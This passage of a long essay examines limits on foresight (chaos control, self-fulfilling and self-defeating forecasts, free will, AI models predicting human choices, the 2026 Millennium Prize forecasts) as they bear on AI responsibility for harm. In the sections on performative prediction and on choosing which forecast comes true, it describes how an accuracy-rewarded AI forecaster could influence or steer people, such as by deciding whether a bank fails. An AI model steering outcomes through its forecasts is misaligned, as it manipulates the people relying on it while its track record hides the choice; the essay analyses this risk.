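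Under Lorenz's doubling rule, for example, the number 2/3 leads to itself, but an error doubles at every step, so a sequence that starts near 2/3 soon moves away from it. Suppose a controller can add a small amount p, no larger than 0.01 in either direction, to the result of each step. If the current number is 2/3 + e, the next is 2/3 − 2e + p, so choosing p = 2e puts the sequence exactly on 2/3. Because p is limited, the controller has to wait until the sequence comes within 0.005 of 2/3 by itself, which takes about 200 steps on average. If p could be no larger than 0.001, the wait would be about ten times longer. *Existence of Unpredictable Solutions and Chaos* (2016) describes the same trade-off between the size of the adjustment and the length of the wait in another simple system.

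Control requires much less precision than prediction. Forecasting this sequence 100 steps ahead requires knowing the first number to about 30 decimal places. A controller who measures each number to three decimal places can hold the sequence near 2/3 indefinitely, because each new measurement replaces the last before its error has time to grow. But the controller must keep measuring and correcting. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* also points out that noise can occasionally throw the system far off its orbit, and the controller must then wait for it to return.

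Engineers can steady some unstable systems without measuring them at all. A rigid pendulum balanced upright normally falls at the slightest touch. But if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright and recovers from small pushes. The condition is

a²ω² > 2gℓ,

where a is how far the pivot moves in each direction, ω is the angular frequency of the vibration, g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ is the pendulum's length. For a 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. Fast vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, which is a standard example of chaos when it swings freely.

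### Whether chaos would hold back a superintelligence

Critics of the argument from chaos object that if planning requires prediction, humans should not be able to plan well either, because unpredictable systems are everywhere. Yet people have landed on the Moon and live through winters in Antarctica, because they found regularities they could rely on. Chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level only if people had already found almost all the useful regularities, and the critics see no good reason to believe that.

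The critics add that an able agent can work around what it cannot predict. It can avoid chaotic situations, as expert pinball players do, or damp or steer them. It can also prepare for every outcome, as people do when they build roofs that keep out rain whether or not it was forecast. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's post commented that people cope with the weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever happens.

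The first objection only partly applies to Heninger and Johnson's argument. They write that chaos does not make intelligence useless and that many tasks still leave ample room to improve on human ability. They claim only that some skills have a low ceiling, which is compatible with everything people have achieved.

Their side can also answer the second objection, because working around chaos has drawbacks. A pinball player who sticks to the safe ramps gives up the rest of the table. AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather would require daily adjustments as new uncertainties grew. Some systems are also too large or too fast to damp. Nobody has a way to calm the whole atmosphere, and AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons at less than a second, so steering a brain's exact activity would require measurements and responses faster than that. Other agents may also resist, and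 another commenter argued that opponents who can react faster could cancel a cleverer agent's nudges.

The critics have the better case about what an AI could achieve overall, since a plan can succeed without a long, detailed forecast. But the need for constant correction matters for responsibility. In the story of the confined AI, the AI makes a single remark and cannot intervene afterwards. Methods for controlling chaos do not make this story more plausible, because they rely on repeated measurements and nudges. An AI that stays involved and can hold a system on a chosen course can also foresee that course, well beyond the horizon of someone who only watches.

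### Different questions, different horizons

The 2026 forecasts show that some features of the climate can be predicted further ahead than others. By May, forecasters were almost certain that the tropical Pacific would be unusually warm in December, but they disagreed about the coming summer in East Asia. *Is the 2026 East Asia Summer Extreme Heat Forecast Credible?* (2026) explains that El Niño alone is a poor guide to summer temperatures in that region, which varied widely in pattern in earlier years when El Niño was developing, such as 1997, 2002 and 2004. Even in November, with the Pacific 2.5°C warmer than normal, the Climate Prediction Center described El Niño's usual local effects as more likely but "not guaranteed".

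Averages over longer periods may be predictable further ahead. Lorenz suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, while ten-year averages might be predictable twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He also forecast that the next ice age would almost surely not begin within a century.

The same system can therefore have different prediction horizons for different questions. Chaos may make it impossible to predict when a harm will occur or who will suffer it, even when it is quite clear that someone is likely to get hurt.

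## Predictions that change what they predict

A hurricane takes the same path whether or not anyone has forecast it, but people often change their plans when they hear a forecast about themselves. Many social predictions are reflexive in this way. Better data and faster computers don't remove the problem, because the forecast is one of the causes of what happens.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

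A self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the idea in a 1948 essay with the story of a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank does fail, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton pointed out that whoever made such a prophecy will then cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start.

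A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. A warning of heavy traffic on one road may clear that road by sending drivers to another. The forecaster doesn't have to announce the forecast. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The refusal reveals the agent's prediction, and the driver may take more care and avoid the accident the agent expected.

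Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts impossible in general. Morgenstern's favourite illustration came from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes flees London on a train to Dover, and Professor Moriarty follows on a faster one. Holmes expects this, so he gets off early, at Canterbury, and watches Moriarty's train go past. A cleverer Moriarty would have expected that and stopped at Canterbury too. A still cleverer Holmes would then have stayed on to Dover, and so on without end.

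Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later found a way out, in which both men choose at random. Given the values that von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned to each outcome, Moriarty should go on to Dover with a probability of 60%, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with the same probability. Moriarty then catches Holmes 48% of the time. Neither man gains anything by knowing the other's odds, so a forecast of the odds would stay correct after publication, unlike a forecast of either man's choice.

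### When a correct public forecast exists

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that reactions do not always rule out a correct public forecast. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows if the forecaster publishes p. A correct public forecast is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it:

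R(p) = p.

If R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes gradually, at least one fixed point exists. When the forecast is a single share, the outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so a continuous R must make the outcome equal the forecast somewhere in that range. For a forecast made up of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties, the result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, any continuous rule that sends each point of a closed, bounded and convex (without holes or dents) set to a point of the same set leaves at least one point where it was.

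Suppose that a candidate loses support when she looks like winning, because some of her supporters stay at home. If the published forecast of her share is p, her actual share is

R(p) = 0.70 − 0.30p.

If a pollster forecasts 55% for a candidate, she will get 53.5%, but a forecast of 53.8% will come true. The exact value is 0.70/1.30. The pollster could also find it by trial and error over a series of similar elections, publishing each result as the next forecast. Starting from 55%, the results would be 53.5%, 53.95% and 53.8%, because each round reduces the error to 30% of what it was.

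Votes come in whole numbers, so R moves in small steps. This hardly matters if voters change their minds at different published figures. With a million such voters, some forecast will be correct to within about one vote.

A more serious difficulty is that the forecaster has to know R, including how people would react to forecasts nobody has ever published. Perdomo notes that the 1954 papers proved only that correct forecasts exist and left open how to find them efficiently. Continuity may also fail in less obvious ways. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

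### When reactions jump

The economist Brian Arthur based a well-known puzzle on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. In a simplified version, the bar has 100 regular customers, and every evening someone publishes a forecast of how many will come. If the forecast is 60 or fewer, all 100 come. If it is above 60, they all stay home.

No forecast can be correct here. If the forecast is 60, 100 people come, and if it is 61, nobody does. The most accurate forecast is 60, which is always off by 40. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because attendance doesn't change continuously with the forecast.

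A forecaster can do better on average by choosing between forecasts at random. Publishing 60 on 60.4% of evenings and 61 on the rest gives an average forecast of 60.4 and an average attendance of 60.4. Perdomo proved much more generally that, however abruptly people react, a forecaster can learn to publish figures that match the outcomes on average, both overall and under many further checks, such as whether the figures are right for each age group. The method starts with a forecasting procedure that works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After n rounds of practice, the forecaster applies one of the n rules used so far, chosen at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much practice roughly halves it.

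This makes the forecasts correct on average but fixes little else. In the cases Perdomo works out in detail, the checks have to vary continuously with the published figure, so they can't fully distinguish a forecast of 60 from one of 61. Yet 100 people come to the bar every time the forecast is 60. The forecasts pass the checks, but a customer who wanted a quiet drink would learn nothing useful from them.

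Publishing a probability doesn't help by itself either, because people can react just as abruptly to one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the published chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak, while any forecast of 50% or less lets it happen, so every possible forecast is wrong.

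A correct forecast becomes possible again if people's reactions vary. Suppose the bar's customers have different limits, spread evenly between 50 and 70, and each stays at home if the forecast exceeds their own. Attendance then falls by five for each extra person forecast, and the fixed point is about 58.3. A forecast of 58 brings 60 people, which is close enough for most purposes. But the bar would not find the fixed point by trial and error if it published each evening's attendance as the next forecast. Starting from a forecast of 58, attendance would be 60, then 50, then 100, and after that the bar would alternate between empty and full.

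The forecaster can also make the forecast conditional on what people do. In the Covid example, "many cases without distancing, few with it" stays correct after publication. This holds only if the forecast affects cases solely through the policymakers' decision. If it also frightened people into staying at home, the number of cases without distancing would change too. No one can check the part of the forecast about the option not taken, either. Still, the conditional forecasts that matter for responsibility can remain correct when a plain forecast of the outcome cannot.

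### A device built to do the opposite

An engineer can deliberately build a device that defeats forecasts, as the bar's customers do by accident. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds in the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. The box needs no randomness or free will, and a simple computer program can do the same. Even Laplace's intelligence would fail to predict which light flashes if it had to give the box its prediction first.

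Scriven had made a bolder claim about people in 1965. He imagined someone who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about anything else at stake in a choice. This person could choose at random among n options, reducing the predictor's chance of being right to 1 in n. But someone who has all the predictor's information can do better, by working out the prediction and choosing something else. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction of that person's choice or no prediction at all.

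Psychologists had long accepted that announcing a prediction to its subject could make it false, but they could keep their predictions to themselves. Scriven thought that secrecy would not help in his case, because the predictor could not reach a true prediction at all.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's argument depends on an unstated premise, that the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both finish their calculations. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the amount of work each needs to do depends on how much the other does. Either could finish against a given opponent if it were powerful enough, but it doesn't follow that both could finish against each other. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and so can't defy it. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't rescue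 the argument, because if the predictor has unlimited time too, both might calculate forever.

Their reply matters for an AI that keeps its forecasts private. A person who wanted to defy such a forecast by working it out would have to match the AI's calculation, which gets harder as AI improves. Choosing at random would still work, but few people make important decisions that way.

Calculating speed stops mattering if the predictor has to reveal its answer by a deadline. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagine a predictor that must write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time. A second system sees the number and then does the opposite. If P is the prediction, a correct one would have to satisfy

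P = not-P,

and neither value does. Suppose that the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. An observer outside the universe could work out in advance that the predictor will write 0 and that the other system will therefore do 1. The predictor itself can know this too. It just can't write down 1, because doing so would make 1 false. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that Scriven was wrong to say that the information implies no correct prediction. It does imply one, but a predictor inside the universe can't always produce it as a physical event without changing the outcome.

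They also suggest that equations in which a prediction depends on itself usually have no solution. This is too pessimistic for quantities that vary continuously, for which the 1954 theorem guarantees a solution. The theorem doesn't apply to the box with two lights because there is nothing between red and green.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks that philosophers have made too much of the puzzle. On this view, it shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction, and has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. As far as foresight is concerned, this is close to what Rummens and Cuypers found. The device prevents a forecaster from truthfully revealing a forecast, but not from making it. Someone who knows how the bar's customers react cannot publish a correct figure, but can be certain that publishing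 60 will fill the bar. That knowledge is foresight in the sense that matters for responsibility, provided the forecaster can keep it private. Scriven's insurance agent could not keep the forecast private, because using it gave it away.

### Predictors that are part of the world

Some forecasts can't be correct even if they are kept private. In *Physical limits of inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert gave a general description of devices that observe, predict or remember, and proved limits on them that don't depend on the laws of physics. No such device can correctly answer every question about the universe that contains it. For example, it can't correctly answer whether its own answer will be "no".

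Wolpert also showed that two devices cannot both predict everything about each other if people can set them up independently. Suppose someone asks machine A whether machine B will answer "yes", and asks B whether A will answer "no". If both are right and A answers "yes", then B answers "yes", so A must answer "no". If both are right and A answers "no", then B answers "no", so A must not answer "no". Both cases are contradictory, so at least one machine must be wrong. The proof would also apply to machines with unlimited memory in a universe without chaos.

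These results rule out Laplace's perfect predictor, at least as an inhabitant of the universe, but they don't quantify how much an imperfect predictor could know. The proofs use questions about the machines' own answers, and an AI that got only such questions wrong would still foresee almost everything relevant to harm. The proofs matter more if several powerful AI systems try to predict one another, since at most one could always succeed.

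Ismael adds that a predictor inside the universe could not gather all the information needed to predict with certainty. Nothing travels faster than light, so some distant events can affect what happens here tomorrow even though no signal from them can reach us today. This limit rarely matters in practice, but a prediction's effect on what it predicts often does. Ismael notes that a forecaster can ignore this effect when predicting the tides in New Zealand, but that it is extremely disruptive in social life, where people constantly act on what they think others expect of them.

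### Models that change their own data

Many machine-learning models make reflexive predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called such predictions performative and gave a general mathematical description of the problem in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They use θ for a model's settings and D(θ) to describe the people and outcomes that result when an organisation uses that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ), which the model helped to create.

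Such a model can be good in two ways. A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data it produces, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose odds shift toward the forecast. The same formulas apply to an invented school with two equally large groups of pupils. With a neutral forecast of 50% for everyone, 70% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group would finish a course. For each percentage point a group's forecast moves above or below 50%, its completion rate moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The error in the last row of the table is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

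| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the stronger group | 75% | 83.3% |
| Stronger pupils who finish | 75% | 76.7% |
| Forecast for the weaker group | 25% | 16.7% |
| Weaker pupils who finish | 25% | 23.3% |
| Mean squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The stable model is exactly right about both groups. The optimal model exaggerates, but its error is lower because the exaggeration makes the pupils' results more predictable. Part of the improvement comes from causing more of the weaker pupils to fail. A developer who rewarded a forecasting system only for accuracy would therefore be rewarding it for influencing people, even without intending to.

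Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. For a single forecast judged by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. In the election, ε is 0.3, so trial and error converged on 53.8%. In the bar with varied customers, ε is 5, and the forecasts never settled. If ε is small and the error meets some further conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together.

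Later work weakens the case for stability as a goal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that many real predictions are partly self-fulfilling. It gives an example in which methods that look for stable models end up at the highest performative risk. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that a forecaster can pass every test of agreement between forecasts and outcomes while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if people did exactly what a forecast led them to do, a forecast of 50% for everyone would turn every outcome into a coin toss. It would be perfectly calibrated, because the event would occur in 50% of cases. A forecast of 100% would also be perfectly calibrated, and would have no error.

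*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes methods that reach stability faster or under weaker assumptions. It warns that some may favour models that produce less varied data, which can increase bias. Other methods are designed to protect under-represented groups while the model settles. These methods do not show which stable outcome would be best for the people concerned.

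### Choosing which forecast comes true

When several forecasts would come true, a trusted forecaster can pick the outcome by choosing which one to publish. Suppose that depositors at a bank like Merton's react to a published forecast of how many of them will withdraw their money. If the forecast is 20% or less, 5% withdraw. If it is 60% or more, 95% do. In between, withdrawals rise steadily with the forecast. Forecasts of 5%, 32% and 95% would each come true if published. The 32% forecast is unstable, because a forecast of 33% leads to withdrawals of about 34%, and if the forecaster kept publishing the latest figure as the new forecast, withdrawals would soon reach 95%.

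Suppose depositors trust a forecaster to estimate the chance that their bank will fail. If the forecaster publishes 5%, they leave their money in and the bank survives, but if the forecaster publishes 95%, they withdraw it and the bank fails. Either forecast would turn out to be right, so nobody could tell from the forecaster's record that the forecaster had a choice between the two outcomes. Each success also gives people more reason to trust the next forecast.

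An accurate forecaster has no such freedom when there is only one fixed point. In the election, publishing a forecast of 70% would hold the candidate to 49% and might make her lose, but everyone would see afterwards that the forecast had been 21 points too high. A forecaster who did this regularly would lose the trust that lets its forecasts affect outcomes.

Ismael describes the extreme case, in which someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be true, so it can choose its answer freely, and if the answer affects the rest of the world, it can choose the one whose effects it prefers. Ismael thinks human decisions work in much the same way, since people settle what they will do by deciding it.

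In *Prophecy*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) argues that prediction promises power over other people more than knowledge of the future. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes her remark that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. He adds that very accurate AI forecasts would not be wholly reassuring if the world's most powerful companies controlled the forecasting systems.

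This goes too far as a claim about all prediction. Tide tables don't let anyone control the tides, and many forecasts about people either lead them to act in ways that make the forecast wrong or can come true at only one value. The claim is most convincing where people tend to do what others expect of them, as in bank runs, fashions and some elections, and where one forecaster has most of the audience. Several competing forecasters would find it harder than a single one to steer depositors, unless they all used the same AI model.

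Steering also requires knowing roughly how people will react to each possible announcement, and a wrong estimate could cause the run that the forecast was meant to prevent. But predicting reactions to a given announcement over the next few days is much easier than predicting years of events in detail. The forecaster can also watch what happens and publish a correction, as when controlling a chaotic system.

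Reflexivity therefore limits foresight mainly for someone who wants to know what will happen regardless of what they say. Before it publishes anything, an AI may be unable to tell whether the bank will survive, because either outcome is possible. But if it understands the depositors well enough, it knows which announcement would bring about each outcome and can choose between them. That knowledge helps determine whether the AI, or its makers, must answer for the forecast it publishes.

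## Human choices and inventions as links in the causal chain

Most causal chains that end in a distant harm pass through other people. Someone reads an AI's answer, decides what to do about it and affects others, who then make their own decisions. There are two reasons to think that these decisions limit the AI's responsibility, and people often confuse them. The first is a claim about what forecasters can know, that nobody can predict free choices and so foresight stops at the first of them. The second is a legal and moral principle, that a free choice ends the responsibility of whoever acted earlier, even if they foresaw it.

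### Freedom and predictability

Libertarians about free will hold that a choice is free only if the person could have chosen differently given exactly the same past and laws of nature. If people make such choices, even Laplace's intelligence could not deduce them all from an earlier state of the world.

Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as it comes from the person's own character and reasons. On this view, a free choice may be easy to predict. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume wrote that a man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon may as well expect it to fly away like a feather as expect to find it there an hour later. A compatibilist would say that whoever takes the purse does so freely, even though the theft was predictable.

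The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems. A libertarian can accept that character makes some choices much more likely than others. If someone has a 95% chance of returning a lost wallet, a forecast of 95% is the best possible, and it is good enough for most purposes. Robert Kane, a leading libertarian, thought that undetermined choices happen mainly when people are torn between strong competing motives, and that those choices shape the character from which later ones follow. Libertarianism therefore rules out certainty about some choices, but someone can be responsible for an outcome without having been certain of it.

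### MacKay's argument

The brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) that people would have a kind of freedom even if their brains worked like clockwork. Suppose a scientist with complete knowledge of Anna's brain calculates that she will accept a job in Leeds. The calculation describes her brain before she hears the forecast. MacKay assumed that a change in belief always involves a change in the brain, so if Anna came to believe the forecast, her brain would be in a different state and the calculation would no longer apply.

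The scientist could allow for this by looking for a fixed point, a forecast that would be correct if Anna believed it. But if she rejects the forecast, her brain is again in a state that the scientist did not assume, and the calculation no longer applies. So Anna would be right to accept the forecast but not wrong to reject it, whereas she would be wrong to reject an accurate forecast of an eclipse.

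MacKay's argument is weaker when believing the forecast wouldn't change the choice. If Anna has wanted this job for years, she may take it whether or not she believes the forecast, and the scientist could know that too. She would then be mistaken to reject the forecast. The argument works best for close decisions, which a belief about the outcome could change.

Even for those decisions, it limits only what someone could tell Anna. MacKay accepted that onlookers who kept quiet might predict her choice correctly, just as they might correctly predict what a device built to defy predictions would do.

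### Chaos in the brain

If chaos amplified the random motion of molecules enough to affect decisions, no scientist could do the calculation MacKay imagined. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), which mainly follows a 2003 review by Korn and Faure, reports evidence of both chaotic and regular behaviour at every scale from single nerve cells upward. In one group of connected guinea pig cells, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

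The same cells can switch between regular and chaotic activity. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds the same way to each flash. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, and above 12, only every fourth. Above 15, the response is chaotic, and people report that the light flickers. In rabbits, the cells that process smells normally fire chaotically but settle into a regular cycle when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned.

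Researchers disagree about whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. Some analyses of electrical recordings from the scalp find chaos in normal activity, while others find patterns that certain kinds of noise could also produce. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and during a seizure uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring the brain a billion times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 12 seconds.

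Experiments since 2003 suggest that very small disturbances spread in the brain. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues estimated that one extra electrical pulse in a single cell of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra pulses in the cells it connects to. They concluded that the brain cannot compute reliably with the exact timing of ordinary pulses and has to use something more robust, such as the average rate at which cells fire. Such coarse-graining would shield behaviour from much of the noise. In *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics* (2022), Toker and colleagues found that the slow electrical rhythms of the waking cortex lie close to the boundary between stability and chaos.

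Small events in the brain can sometimes affect behavior. Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when they felt electrical stimulation of the cortex, then stimulated one cell at a time. This sometimes changed what a rat did, although the effect was small. Close human decisions may also depend on events this small, but nobody has traced a decision back to one.

AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain. The evidence supports this for exact brain activity, but much less for behaviour. In its review, AI Impacts itself rejects as clearly false the claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in every respect. Someone may be able to predict a colleague's route to work months ahead without being able to predict the state of her neurons a minute ahead. People predict one another from habits, interests and circumstances rather than neurons, and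 AI models can do the same.

### How well AI predicts single choices

Centaur is the best-known attempt to build a general model of human choices. Binz and colleagues built it by further training a Meta language model on about 10 million choices that 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They tested it on people whose data they had left out of the training. From the instructions and everything a person had done so far, Centaur estimated the probability of each possible next choice.

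Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. The average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice was 0.44 for Centaur and 0.56 for the specialised models, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57%.

This is an improvement, but it would not let anyone predict far along a causal chain. At 64% accuracy per choice, the chance of predicting ten choices in a row is about 1 in 80, and for a hundred choices it is about 1 in 10 billion billion. Everyday choices are often easier to predict than those in experiments, many of which deliberately present people with close decisions. But even at 99% per choice, the chance of predicting a hundred in a row is only 37%.

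Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur captures human thought. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall far longer strings of digits than any person can. Liu and Ding removed or replaced the instructions for several tasks and found that it still predicted some of the original choices well, so it may rely partly on patterns in people's answers instead of understanding the task. A forecaster can legitimately use such patterns as evidence, because people do repeat themselves, but the patterns may not carry over to a new situation.

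Another criticism, which bears more directly on foresight, is that a model can predict the next step well but still simulate a long sequence poorly. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur act as a participant, continuing from its own simulated choices instead of a real person's. Its behaviour then diverged systematically from what people do.

Other researchers have built models, often called digital twins, of particular people. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. It matched about 69% of the answers. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model reproduced people's answers about 85% as well as they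 did.

Results were worse in a broader test by Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025), which compared digital twins with the people they represented on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. Detailed information about each person helped show how people differed from one another but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers. Better models will probably raise these figures, but Park's retest shows that even people's own answers imperfectly predict what they will answer two weeks later.

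### Single choices and stable totals

Totals can be much more predictable than the choices that make them up. Laplace remarked in his essay on probabilities that the number of letters the Paris post office could not deliver because of faulty addresses hardly changed from year to year, although nobody could have predicted who would address a letter badly.

Suppose that each of 10,000 people independently has a 30% chance of buying a product. The best guess about each person is that they won't buy it, and this guess will be wrong for about 3,000 of them. But the total number of buyers will be between 2,900 and 3,100 about 97% of the time, because chance variations among individuals mostly cancel out.

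Errors in predicting individual decisions cancel only if people decide more or less independently. If the correlation between any two people's decisions is just 0.01, the typical error in the total grows from about 46 buyers to about 460. In a bank run, where depositors copy one another, the total may be as hard to predict as any one person's choice.

Language models also predict groups better than individuals. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the average effects of the treatments in 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, far higher than the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for individuals. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

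An agent that deals with millions of people can often foresee a harm without predicting what each person will do. An AI that gives the same dangerous advice to a million users may not know which of them will follow it, but it can estimate how many will, so the unpredictability of individual choices does not excuse the total harm.

### Popper and MacIntyre on inventions

People also discover things, and a discovery is harder to predict than a choice between known options. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper based a general argument on this:

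1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's reason for the second premise is that a forecaster who could state tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. In his words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He argued that neither a scientist nor a calculating machine can predict its own future results. He did accept some social predictions, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under certain conditions.

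Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe the rim, spokes and hub, and that description is itself the invention, so it can no longer be predicted.

MacIntyre counted such conceptual innovation among four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The second was that people cannot predict decisions they have not yet made, or anything that depends on those decisions. The third was the game-like side of social life, in which people try to anticipate others without being anticipated themselves, as Holmes and Moriarty did. The fourth was accident. He also listed things that make life predictable, including shared timetables, statistical regularities, the constraints of nature and the effects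 of social conditions such as class. He thought people need some predictability to carry out long projects and some unpredictability to avoid being at the mercy of other people's plans.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

A case from 2026 helps show how much these arguments rule out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and six were still unsolved by 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer the top superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, though this group also included AI systems of similar ability.

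The forecast failed within months. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. The agents found a case in which the equations break down, or "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026).

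A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced it with the company's model Claude, and independent mathematicians verified it with several computer programs. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

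Popper's argument explains why nobody could have written out the proof in advance, but not why the forecasters were wrong about the date, because one can predict that a proof will arrive without having it. In MacIntyre's example of the wheel, nobody in the Stone Age could even ask when someone would invent it. Mathematicians, however, had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely 167 years earlier, and most of them expected it to be true.

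A defender of Popper could reply that nobody knows how hard a problem is before solving it, so the date also depends on the missing knowledge. That justifies uncertainty, but it doesn't explain why so many forecasts erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

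Some evidence pointed to an earlier date. AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A few people expected a result soon, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. He was wrong about the company, but his date was off by only a few months. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also notes that AI experts have in the past predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

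One surprise would prove little, since events with a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. But if we read the 10% forecast as the chance of a second solution after the first, the forecasts gave the two together a chance of about 1 in 200. Along with the pattern Todd describes, this suggests a mistake that better forecasters could have avoided, and therefore a practical limit on prediction.

Some low forecasts depended on how long official recognition takes as well as on what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel about problems that the Clay Institute recognised as solved, and recognition takes at least two years from publication. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 mainly because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. The prizes were still unclaimed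 in early December 2026, so his 2% may turn out to be well judged, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI could do.

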